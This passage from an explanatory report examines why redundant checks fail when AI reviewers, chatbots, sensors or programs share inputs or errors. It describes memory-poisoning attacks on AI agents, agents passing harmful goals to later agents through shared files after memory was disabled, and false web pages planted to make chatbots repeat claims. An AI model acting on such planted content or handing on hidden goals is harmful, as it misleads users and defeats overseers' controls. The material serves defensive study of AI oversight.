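He and Yu tested these ideas in a simulation that used no language models. Each simulated reviewer erred at random with a programmed probability, and each faulty trial corrupted only one evidence path. The figures below are the shares of unsafe actions that a panel of three reviewers approved while that fault was active.

| Panel | κ when two must approve | Unsafe approvals, two of three | Unsafe approvals, all three |
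|---|---|---|---|
| One model, shared evidence | 1 | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Different models, shared evidence | 1 | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| One model, separate evidence | 2 | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Different models, separate evidence | 2 | 6.7% | 0.1% |

Simple arithmetic nearly reproduces the results. Suppose that a reviewer with corrupted evidence approves an unsafe action 90 per cent of the time, and one with clean evidence does so 4 per cent of the time. With shared evidence, the chance that at least two of three approve is

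3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ ≈ 97 per cent

With separate evidence, only one reviewer has the corrupted source, and the chance is

0.9 × (1 − 0.96²) + 0.1 × 0.04² ≈ 7 per cent

The simulation therefore checks that the program does what the theory describes. Its "different models" were labels on the same kind of random draw, so the result is not evidence that using different models fails to help. The low rate of unsafe approvals with separate evidence also depends on corrupting only one of the three sources. If two were wrong, the same error rates would give unsafe approvals about 82 per cent of the time.

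Larger panels did worse when all reviewers shared the corrupted source. A single reviewer approved 96.2 per cent of the unsafe actions, while panels of five and seven, deciding by majority vote, approved all of them. When each reviewer is wrong more often than right, a majority vote makes an error more likely. With five reviewers and three approvals required, unsafe approvals fell to 11.6 per cent when the corrupted source reached only two reviewers, and to 0.2 per cent when it reached only one.

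Separate evidence also made reviewers disagree much more often. In the three-member panels, copies of one model disagreed in about 26 per cent of faulty trials when they shared evidence, and in about 91 per cent when each had its own. A system that records only the majority's decision discards this warning, much as the A321's fault display showed the one working vane as faulty.

He and Yu also prepared 120 tasks for real language models, 80 of them unsafe. In each unsafe task, one evidence package is false and two are true, and either true package is enough to decide correctly. He and Yu had not run the tasks on any language model when they published them.

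### Real models reading one misleading feed

In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), five copies of a language model read the same social-media feed in each trial and judged whether it supported a rumour. The posts drew on true material, but other agents had selected and ordered them to suggest a conclusion that none of the posts established.

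In one case, posts about a siege at a Sydney café mentioned hostages and a count of 13 people. Three of the five copies accepted that there were 13 hostages, although the posts did not say that all 13 were hostages. The majority vote therefore accepted the rumour. Another model, acting as judge, read the five reports and the original feed and also accepted it.

Twelve of 14 models accepted more than 65 per cent of the 1,090 rumours in individual runs. Acceptance stayed above 50 per cent after a majority vote or a judge's review. The judge sometimes caught a mistake, as when it rejected a claim about the Ottawa shooting that four of the five copies had accepted.

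These percentages measure how often models accepted claims that the posts did not establish, though such claims can still be true. The experiment compared voting with using a judge. It did not compare shared feeds with separate ones, so it doesn't show how much separation would help. It does show that real models can make the same error and that a vote can fail to remove it. Tracing each post to its source would not necessarily have exposed the trick, because there was real material behind each one.

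Hu and colleagues built a monitor that checks whether any single post directly supports the claim, and this worked better than counting opinions. When they told the models the monitor's result, the accuracy of the models' decisions rose by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points, with the feed unchanged.

### Shared memory, files and tools

Agents often store notes from one session and read them in later ones. A false note can affect every decision that relies on it. If several agents use the same store, the false note becomes a shared input for all of them.

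*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich, 2026) traced how malicious instructions travel through memory, using 155 task sequences that each ran over several sessions. All five memory systems tested were susceptible, although the effects on later behaviour varied substantially.

Checking each note as the agent stores it isn't enough, according to *MemPoison* (2026). Some notes look plausible one at a time and mislead only when the agent retrieves them together, like the posts about the Sydney siege. Others have no effect until an ordinary request triggers them.

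Replacing an agent's model may not fix the fault. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents given harmful goals could store them for a later agent to pursue, even one that ran on a different model. When the researchers disabled the memory system, some agents passed the goals on through shared files. A panel of different models is therefore poor protection if they all read the same notes.

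A shared tool can also remove evidence. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a common rule for deleting personal data. If the rule is too broad, it also deletes legitimate text for every agent, while the log records each deletion as a problem solved. The agents may then agree because they are all missing the same text. The paper catalogues this as a risk, and no actual case is known.

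Separate evidence helps only if the agents use it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies 1,430 records of agents that failed to find, share or use evidence properly. In 300 of these records, agents ignored a relevant result that was available or did not share it with those who needed it. Agents misread a result in only 14 records. He and Yu's simulation assumes that a reviewer with clean evidence nearly always votes correctly, which may overestimate real agents.

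### Counting sources instead of votes

A later paper, *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026), removes the vote altogether and tests a replacement with real models, though on different tasks from the 120. He and Yu argue that discussion makes agents more alike. In their mathematical model, each agent moves part of the way towards the group's average in every round. If agents move halfway and nothing else changes their opinions, their disagreement shrinks to an eighth of its original size after three rounds. Their errors become almost perfectly correlated, and by the effective-number formula, five agents count as little more than one.

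*The Consensus Trap* (2026) found that letting agents influence one another can help. When most agents followed an instruction that favoured the same wrong answer, voting on finished answers reinforced the error. Accuracy improved substantially when the agents took turns extending a single line of reasoning, because the uncorrupted minority could insert corrections. The two findings are compatible because *The Consensus Trap* used reasoning problems with checkable answers, where an agent can recognise a good correction by following it. An agent can't in this way check a claim about how many queries a replica is handling, because the number can't be worked out by reasoning alone.

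*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proposes having an auditor examine the evidence at the point where the agents' reasoning diverges. This could keep a well-informed minority from being outvoted, but agents that all rely on the same stale feed may never diverge.

The replacement that He and Yu propose counts physical sources. Suppose a database's main server stops answering queries. If it has crashed, promoting a replica to take over restores service. But if the server is still working and a network fault only makes it appear down, promoting a replica leaves two servers accepting changes, and their data can conflict.

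In He and Yu's example, promoting a server to lead requires evidence from three sources: the ordinary query path, a separate management connection, and the record of which server holds the lead. Five agents that cite the same missing reply count as one source. The agents propose explanations and submit proofs, but fixed software checks the proofs and permits an action only if the action would be safe under every explanation that the evidence has not ruled out.

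The first trial used five models and 40 incidents. Debate among the models authorised three unsafe actions and the strict check authorised none, a difference that could be due to chance. The strict check also blocked all 19 repairs the incidents needed. It rejected 140 proofs, 95 of which were valid, because the software discarded an agent's proof if the agent had voted to wait or investigate further. The software then carried out none of the 549 investigations the agents had requested.

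He and Yu separated the proofs from the votes, let the software gather more evidence, and tested the new version on 36 other incidents. They ran each incident five times with three different panels. In 465 runs where its assumptions held, the system permitted no unsafe action and made 133 of the 135 needed repairs. He and Yu wrote and labelled all the incidents themselves, so the result still needs an outside test.

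### Wrong provenance records

In 75 runs of the same experiment, He and Yu deliberately broke one of the system's assumptions, and the system permitted unsafe actions in 47 of them. These runs were based on five incidents. In one, the list of sources misclassified what a source depended on, so the software could count evidence as independent when it wasn't. The others included an incomplete list of possible faults and more faulty sources than the design allowed for.

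Even valid signatures on each measurement don't show that two honest senders depend on the same database. An attacker who can alter the provenance records can make three copies of one feed look like three sources.

In their first paper, He and Yu recommend treating any unknown dependency as shared. Their proposed controller calculates κ after the vote from records of what each reviewer read, and refuses an approved action if κ is too low. This is cautious, but it could make the controller unusable. Most sources in one company probably share a cloud provider, a network or an administrator somewhere. If the controller counts all of these, κ will often be 1 and the controller will block nearly every action. The designer still has to decide which shared faults are likely enough to include in the calculation.

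### The time that separate evidence takes

Fetching another measurement can be quick. In He and Yu's software tests, a simulated query to a separate source typically took 20 milliseconds, while a call to a language model in the first trial typically took about 16 seconds. On a real database cluster, promoting a replacement server after the main one failed took about 10 seconds when automatic and 57 to 67 seconds when supervised by a model. Much of the difference came from a deliberate 35-second wait for the old server's leader status to expire, so He and Yu caution against comparing these times directly.

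Gathering separate evidence before approving an action takes time, and how much the delay matters depends on the action. Waiting an hour to delete an idle replica costs an hour of hosting fees, but when the main database is down, checking prolongs the outage. Separate evidence is therefore easiest to justify for deletions, which are hard to undo and seldom urgent.

In the repeated tests, one model with access to all the measurements made 43 of 45 needed repairs, while five copies of it, each with part of the measurements, made all 45. The five copies took about four times as long per incident and cost $22.27 in total, compared with $5.20 for the single model. Both of the single model's failures involved the same incident, so the test gives only weak evidence that five copies are more reliable than one.

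### A fault in the model itself

The calculation behind the simulation omits faults in the reviewers' shared model. A panel of three copies of one model, each with its own source, has κ = 2 under a two-of-three rule only because no listed fault affects all three copies. He and Yu acknowledge that adding such a fault would expose the whole panel and lower κ to 1.

Repeated runs of one model tend to err together. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 approve-or-reject votes from 28 models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. They assumed each vote depended on whether a hidden score passed a cut-off, and estimated how strongly these scores were correlated. For repeated runs of the same model, the median correlation was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84. Taking the majority of three runs barely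 improved the decisions.

If each reviewer is right with probability p and the scores have correlation ρ, the error of an unlimited majority vote falls no lower than

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a model that is right 80 per cent of the time, a correlation of 0.84 gives a floor of about 18 per cent. An unlimited number of votes would therefore reduce the error only from 20 per cent to 18.

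Li and Hai's results are strong evidence against the assumption in *The Six Sigma Agent* that different seeds make errors independent, at least for approve-or-reject decisions. The results apply less to He and Yu's panels with separate evidence, because Li and Hai's runs all judged the same items, and copies that read different evidence may err together less often.

Different models can sometimes disagree usefully. In one of He and Yu's later tests, the trusted rules included a false one. Two Claude models did not use it, but two GPT models and a Qwen model applied it as instructed, and the system permitted an unsafe action. If the panel had included only models that left the rule out, the system might have blocked the action, but He and Yu regard such omissions as luck rather than a safeguard. Models from different companies can also share errors, because they learn from much of the same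 text.

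## AI models that read the same web pages and learned from the same text

Models from different companies can make the same mistake for two reasons. If they search the web before answering, they may all find the same false page. Even without searching, they may repeat an error from text they were all trained on. A model that cannot search is therefore an independent check against a false page published last week, but not against an old misconception in the shared training text.

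### One false page, several chatbots

A chatbot with web search turns the user's question into search queries, retrieves some pages and writes an answer from those that look relevant. If hardly anyone has written about the subject, the answer depends on a few pages. Researchers call this shortage of pages a data void.

In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a page that ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists, citing a championship that doesn't exist. According to his account in CleanTechnica's *Hacking AI in Simple Ways to Spread Misinformation* (2026), Google's Gemini, the AI summaries above Google's search results and ChatGPT were repeating the claim in less than 24 hours, but Anthropic's Claude did not. Two of the three products that failed belong to Google, so the failures came from two companies.

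A Swedish team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström invented an eye disease called bixonimania. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) reports that the team put fake papers about it online and that ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot treated the disease as real.

In a controlled test for *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) wrote 56 false claims on subjects with little or no reliable coverage, such as that small aircraft at the Singapore Airshow are always red. They published one page for each claim and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro neutral, excited and sceptical questions. The planted page appeared in 31 per cent of the answers, and nearly all of those answers used its content as well as linking to it. The chatbots attached a warning to only about a quarter of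 the planted content they used.

Of the 56 pages, 41 were on an established site or on new sites that the researchers had submitted to Google for indexing, and these appeared in 42.3 per cent of answers. That is enough to account for the whole result:

42.3 × 41 / 56 ≈ 31 per cent

The other 15 pages, on new sites that nobody had submitted, must therefore have appeared rarely, if at all. A planted page evidently has to get into a search index first, and chatbots that use the same index share an input.

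Guerra and colleagues found no large difference between the three models, but the models may have repeated different pages. All three would have repeated about 3 per cent of the pages in common if each had repeated a random 31 per cent, and 31 per cent if they had all repeated the same ones. A user who asks a second chatbot to check the first would need to know which figure is closer to the truth.

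### Nine websites with one author

Chatbots differ in which web pages they read. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) collected 17,211 citations from ten AI search services, some of which mainly used the Chinese web and others the English web. On average, two services shared only about six or seven of their 20 most-cited sites, although Google and Grok had eight of their top ten in common.

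AI services that cite different web pages can still be relying on the same source. Liu and colleagues posted articles about an invented concept on nine publishing sites, and within a week eight of the ten services had cited at least one of them. The services did not all have to find the same page, because the same people had written all nine, and anyone who counted websites would have mistaken one source for nine.

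Planted articles had much less influence when people had already discussed the subject widely. After a service first cited a planted article on the invented concept, 63 per cent of its answers from then on cited one, and 32 per cent repeated distinctive claims from it. For articles that took a position on a widely discussed subject, these figures were 19 and 3.5 per cent.

Repetition can also make a false claim more convincing. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) gave misleading documents to Gemini Deep Research, a version of Gemini that writes long reports, while leaving its web search on. The system adopted the false conclusion in 27 per cent of cases when given one such document and 54 per cent when given three, but a fourth and fifth made little difference. The apparent authority of the source mattered more. Three documents that seemed highly authoritative misled the system in 54 per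 cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for sources of low authority. The study supplied the documents directly, so these figures don't account for the chance that a search would have missed them.

### Two audits of the Pravda network

The best-known dispute about planted material concerns Pravda, a network of about 150 websites that republish claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. It published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, but its English-language site averaged fewer than 1,000 visitors a month. This suggests that the network may be aimed at search engines and AI models.

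NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers, according to *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). Seven months later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) put the figure at 5 per cent for four chatbots.

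| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 13 yes-or-no questions |
| Answers | 450 from ten chatbots | 416 from four chatbots |
| What counted as repeating a claim | Stating it as fact, or with only a caveat | Confirming it |
| Answers that repeated the claim | 151 (34%) | 21 (5%) |
| Answers that linked to Pravda | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

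The two audits disagree much less in the last row than in the row above it. The chatbots linked to Pravda at fairly similar rates in both, so most of the larger gap must come from how the researchers asked their questions and counted the answers.

NewsGuard tested each claim with three prompts: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request from a user trying to produce disinformation. A chatbot that complies with the third kind may be following instructions without having been misled by any page. These requests made up 150 of the 450 prompts, close to the number of times the chatbots repeated a claim, but they cannot explain all the failures because chatbots also failed on the other two kinds. When asked neutrally whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, four of the ten chatbots said yes and cited Pravda. Six accepted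 the premise of "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", although Ukraine's president had not banned Trump's social network. Alyukov and colleagues used a neutral version of that question, asking whether Zelensky had banned it.

They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for grouping claims that a chatbot repeated with claims it flagged as disinformation. The second complaint seems only partly fair, because NewsGuard had a separate category for answers that refuted a claim, though it did count answers that repeated a claim with a warning.

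Timing may have mattered too. Alyukov and colleagues ran their tests on 22 April 2025, about seven weeks after NewsGuard published its audit, and took five of their 13 questions from it. The companies could have corrected some of the answers to those five questions in between.

All 34 links to Pravda in the later audit came in response to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Three broad questions, including whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, produced none. Alyukov and colleagues therefore attributed these links to data voids, since reputable outlets had debunked the broad claims but never written about the narrow ones. They found little evidence that Russia had "groomed" the models by planting enough material to change what they learn or retrieve.

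Only four of the 21 false answers cited Pravda in support of a false claim, although 34 answers in total contained Pravda links. Gemini gave about two-thirds of the false answers and never linked to Pravda. The errors could have come from other websites, from training or from fabrication by the chatbots, but Alyukov and colleagues thought fabrication unlikely because several chatbots failed on the same questions.

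Data voids and deliberate planting are compatible explanations, and Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes both. The experiment with 56 false claims shows that a publisher can deliberately create a data void by inventing a term, then fill that void. Alyukov and colleagues could not rule out a deliberate campaign, but they noted that Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not other outlets have covered the subject.

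Planted pages may also reach models that never search the web. According to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, Wikipedia contributors regularly cited Pravda sites as sources, and AI companies commonly train models on Wikipedia. Nobody has shown how much this has changed what the models learned.

### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Two good models often agree because both are right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) removed that effect by looking only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counting how often the two models chose the same wrong answer. They used the published results of two leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on multiple-choice questions.

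| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The rate expected by chance is lower on HuggingFace because most of its questions offer ten answers, while Helm's offer four. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs matched 30 job descriptions. The models' ratings also differed from human ratings in strongly correlated ways.

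When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for those similarities. On Helm, their regression implies that two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time when both are wrong. For two that are each one standard deviation more accurate, the figure is about 74 per cent. On HuggingFace, the same increase in accuracy adds only about 5 percentage points.

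Some dependencies between models are invisible from outside. A Google model and one from a company called Writer chose the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. Someone who picked these two for variety would have gained very little of it.

Later studies also found that models make similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 when a few extreme questions were given less weight. By the effective-number formula, averaging 15 estimates with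 a correlation of 0.65 is equivalent to averaging about one and a half independent ones.

None of these studies proves that shared training text is the cause. Some wrong answers are tempting to anyone who half understands the question. The answer key may also be wrong, in which case models that are right will all appear to make the same mistake.

A faulty answer key could even make agreement rise with accuracy. Suppose the key is wrong for 3 questions in 100, both models answer those correctly, and they agree on a third of their real errors by chance. If two weak models are both marked wrong on 30 questions, they will agree on 3 + 27/3 = 12 of them, or 40 per cent. If two strong models are both marked wrong on 8, they will agree on 3 + 5/3, or 58 per cent. This probably does not explain the whole pattern, but it is a reason to be careful when comparing very accurate models.

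### A vote among three models

Suppose that three models answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions and that each gets 100 wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong on the same question is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

so a majority vote gets about 28 questions wrong instead of 100.

*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) represents shared errors as an occasional state in which every voter is more likely to fail. In an invented example, 50 of the 1,000 questions are traps, perhaps because a popular misconception appears in much of the training text. Each model gets a trap wrong 86 per cent of the time and any other question wrong 6 per cent of the time. Each model still makes 43 + 57 = 100 errors, but the vote now gets about 47 traps and 10 other questions wrong.

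| Errors | Questions the vote gets wrong | Chance of error when all three agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 28 | 0.14% |
| Partly shared, through traps | 57 | 3.9% |
| Identical | 100 | 10% |

With traps, the vote still removes 43 of a single model's 100 errors. The greater danger is that an operator who assumes the models err independently will trust a unanimous answer too much. Such an answer is almost 30 times as likely to be wrong as that operator would think.

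Adding models would eliminate most of the 10 ordinary errors but none of the errors on traps. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the general rule that, as voters are added, a majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Here that share is 5 per cent. If each model got a trap wrong only 40 per cent of the time, enough votes would correct those errors too.

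Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer on groups of similar AI models, recommends treating unanimous agreement on unfamiliar or ambiguous questions as a possible warning sign. This makes sense for questions likely to contain traps. On other questions, unanimity is good evidence that the answer is right, and even in the middle row of the table it cuts the chance of error from 10 per cent to about 4 per cent.

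### When one model grades another

Companies often have one model grade another's answers because people would take too long to check them all. If the grader has no answer key, it compares each answer with the one it would give, so it marks errors the two models share as correct.

Suppose a grader would itself get 80 of 100 questions right, and the model it grades gets 60 right. Both are right on 55 questions and both are wrong on 15. If they choose the same wrong answer on 60 per cent of those 15, as the average pair on Helm would, the grader awards

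55 + 0.6 × 15 = 64

The model gains 9 marks for wrong answers that matched the grader's errors and loses 5 for right answers that the grader got wrong. If their errors had matched only by chance, the model would have gained 5 undeserved marks instead of 9, and its total would have been correct.

A model that is better than its grader will instead score too low. Suppose the model gets 90 questions right, the grader gets 77 of those right too, and both are wrong on 7 others. The model will score about 81, because the grader marks 13 of its correct answers as wrong and accepts about 4 of the answers they both got wrong.

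When Kim and colleagues used each grader's own answers as the answer key, graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. A grader that has a trusted answer key, or can run a program to check whether it works, relies much less on its own judgment. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring the error for each pair of grader and model on questions with known answers.

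### When combining models improves accuracy

If two models fail on different questions, they can correct each other's errors, so the combination can be more accurate than either model alone. The gain depends on how accurate the models are and how correlated their errors are.

A vote can lose to its best member even without shared errors. Suppose that one model is right 95 per cent of the time and two others 80 per cent, all independently. The majority is right when both weaker models are, or when exactly one of them is and the strong model agrees:

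0.8² + 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.95 = 94.4 per cent

The two weaker models would have to be right slightly more often to be worth a vote each.

This may partly explain the results on Colombian law. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best model alone scored 90.5. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the models with the correct answer were often in the minority. Someone who didn't know in advance which model was best might still have preferred the vote to picking one at random.

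If five of seven voters are versions of one model, they can outvote the other two even though their five votes carry little more information than one. *Hidden Clones* (2026) proposes giving each family of related models one vote, which helps when models within a family share more errors than models from different families. This method makes no difference when the families are all the same size.

A simple majority may not be the best rule. Li and Hai chose how many approvals to require based on the cost of each kind of mistake and how the models' errors were related. This reduced the total cost of errors by about 16 per cent compared with majority voting on their four tests.

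Accuracy sometimes matters more than variety among models. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which employers used models to rank applicants. When all employers used the same randomly chosen model, the best applicants were less likely to be hired than under any other arrangement that used language models. Employers did best when each used one of five recent models from different companies, even though those models were more correlated with each other than a random selection of older and newer ones.

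The same simulation shows how hard it can be to tell a shared error from a shared correct judgement. When 20 employers each used a different model and interviewed their top quarter, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been random and unrelated, the figure would have been about 0.3 per cent. Some of those applicants were probably unsuited to the job, but an observer could not tell which ones from the 20 matching rejections alone.

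## Remedies and their limits

Systems that share an error can produce matching outputs, so a remedy has to do more than count how many systems agree. Designers can prevent systems from interfering with one another, add a data source that the fault cannot affect, combine data using a method that does not assume errors are independent, or limit what a system may do when its data look wrong.

### Deconfliction

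Deconfliction keeps systems from interfering with or attacking one another by giving each its own space, time, frequency or targets. A planner might keep drones below 300 metres and helicopters above 600, have two radars take turns transmitting, or have one ship shoot down missiles coming from the north and another those from the south.

If a plan sets limits for each unit, the units don't have to recognise each other. Each unit only has to know its own limits and keep to them, as with the return corridors proposed after the Patriot shootdowns. If 20 units rely on identification instead, 190 pairs could mistake each other for enemies.

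Assigning targets also prevents wasted shots. If four ships each pick one of four incoming missiles at random, the chance that they cover all four is

4 × 3 × 2 × 1 / 4⁴ ≈ 9 per cent

Using separate frequencies can prevent false readings. If Postol's hypothesis about the false missile detections in Iraq is right, Patriot radars on well-separated frequencies would not have mistaken reflections of one another's signals for targets. Database clusters use time in a similar way. When the lead server stops responding, they wait for its right to lead to expire before replacing it, so they don't have to determine whether it has failed.

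The plan is itself a shared input, which is its weakness. If a planner types 3,000 feet instead of 13,000, two groups of aircraft may end up at the same altitude while following their instructions exactly. A late plan is just as dangerous. If commanders move a corridor every two hours to keep the enemy from learning it, and the new plan takes 15 minutes to reach every unit, some units are following the old plan an eighth of the time. Batteries could hold fire in both the old and new corridors during those 15 minutes, but that leaves more of the sky undefended.

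Units also have to know where they are. If two aircraft can each stray 2 kilometres from their lanes, the lanes need a gap of at least 4 kilometres. If a false satellite signal shifts both aircraft 10 kilometres east, the distance between them stays the same, so they are no more likely to collide. But they may fly into airspace where a ground battery, whose surveyed position the signal doesn't affect, is free to fire.

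An air corridor marks where friendly aircraft should be, but an air-defense crew cannot assume that every aircraft in it is friendly, because an enemy who learns the route can use it too.

### Tracing each source upstream

Nuclear warning relies on two kinds of sensor because few faults can reach both. To find out whether that holds for a particular pair of sources, someone has to list the faults. He and Yu link each fault to every AI reviewer that it can reach, and their method can be adapted to sensors and records:

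1. Write down the decision and the wrong value that would make it harmful.
2. Start where the decision uses each reading and work back through the display, software, network and sensor to the thing measured. Include clocks, power supplies, reference data and maintenance crews.
3. At each stage, list what could go wrong and mark every source that the fault would reach.
4. Pick out the faults that reach enough sources to cause the harmful decision.
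5. For each of these, reroute a source, add another, or record the remaining risk.
6. Feed in a false value at each shared point and check whether any other source exposes it. Repeat this after every change to the system.

An air defence crew might compare a ground radar's track of an aircraft with the position the aircraft broadcasts. The track comes from radio reflections and the broadcast position comes from a satellite receiver, so the two seem independent.

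| Fault | Does it reach the radar track? | Does it reach the broadcast position? |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing near the aircraft | No | Yes |
| Spoofing across the whole area | Yes, if the radar's clock follows GPS | Yes |
| Radar echoes from rain | Yes | No |
| Error in the software that puts both on one map | Yes | Yes |
| Display showing old data | Yes | Yes |

A clock error of one second would misplace an aircraft flying at 450 knots by only about 230 metres. The last two faults are more serious because they could put both symbols in the same wrong place. Bochardt and Uhlmann (2010) give a similar example in *On the Equivalence of the General Covariance Union*, in which engineers use the same approximate equations to convert observations from different radars to common coordinates. This makes the errors related, and it may be impossible to work out exactly how.

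A fault that reaches two sources may not corrupt both. He and Yu therefore distinguish the smallest number of faults that could reach enough reviewers from the number needed to cause an unsafe approval, which may be larger. Designing for the smaller number is more cautious.

The list of dependencies will have gaps, so *Cognitive Admission Control* (2026), a research proposal for AI agents, would reject any checker whose dependencies are unknown. Like He and Yu, it calculates the smallest number of faults that could cause a wrong approval. That number is infinite if every group able to approve an action includes a checker with no listed faults, so without the rule, a panel that nobody had studied would appear to be the safest.

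Even a careful analyst can list only faults that somebody has thought of. Before the Perpignan crash, an analyst would have had to realise that rinsing the fuselage could block two vanes at once.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Swanwick's two computers failed together because they ran the same program, so one possible remedy is to give each computer a different program. In N-version programming, several people or teams each write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently.

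Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a small missile-defence program that had to decide from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

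Six of the versions never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, only about 127 shared failures would have been expected.

Some programmers had made the same mistake when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 180 degrees if that point lies between the other two and zero if it lies at an end. These programmers forgot one of the two possibilities. The mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, but all 37 cases were among the 231.

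Voting removed most failures in Knight and Leveson's later figures, which put the average failure rate at about 700 per million cases for one version and 40 per million for three versions that vote. If the versions had failed independently, the rate with voting would have been about one per million.

### The dispute over the experiment

The main critics of the Knight and Leveson experiment were Algirdas Avizienis, one of the originators of N-version programming, and three of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics considered the programming process casual, the problem too small to allow much variety, and 200 acceptance tests too few. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous method would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. In a study he ran with such a method, the 82 faults removed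 before acceptance included only one identical pair.

Knight and Leveson replied that this count does not measure independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Avizienis's study had not tested whether its versions failed together more often than expected by chance. His specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, which left programmers less room to differ. Researchers on a NASA project that used a similar method, including one of the critics, had also rejected the hypothesis of independence.

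The NASA result is the strongest of these replies because it did not depend on Knight and Leveson's students. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that minor changes in software development would probably do little to reduce shared failures. This is weaker as outside confirmation because Knight and Leveson had run the original experiment. The objection about size remains fair, since the programs had at most about 1,000 lines and Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs.

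Anyone who relies on failures being independent has to show that they are, and for the most critical software this may be impossible. US aviation rules required failures of critical aircraft systems to be "extremely improbable", which in practice meant no more than one per billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can establish independence at such low failure rates.

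### Separate programs written by AI

AI has made it easy to produce extra versions of a program. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI agents had written in three programming languages. At least two programs failed on the same case 429 times in a million, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs contained the same geometric error. To find the smallest circle around three points, they used the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than necessary.

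Groups of three programs that voted failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for a single program. This is weaker evidence for voting than Ron and colleagues claim, because one very poor program caused more than half of all the failures. Discarding that program would have reduced the single-program average to about 173.

A larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), tested programs from 12 models on 224 problems and found that voting gave a modest benefit. The chance of passing every test for a problem was 88 per cent for a single version and 91 per cent for five versions that voted. This gain was 44 per cent of what independent failures would have allowed, and the share fell below 30 per cent when all the versions came from one model. Using different models helped much more than using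 different programming languages or prompts.

None of these experiments tested a false input, which would have misled even flawless versions.

### Combining tracks when dependence is unknown

Two tracks put an aircraft's position at 100 and 102 kilometres along a route. Each has an error variance of 4, so its typical error is 2 kilometres. If the errors are independent, the standard rule adds the inverses of the variances:

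1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂ = 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2

Averaging two tracks that each have a variance of 4 gives a combined variance of 2 if their errors are independent. But if both tracks came from one sensor and contain the same error, averaging them removes none of it, and the true variance is still 4. *State Estimation* (2026) describes the general mistake, in which combining an estimate with a copy of itself halves its stated variance.

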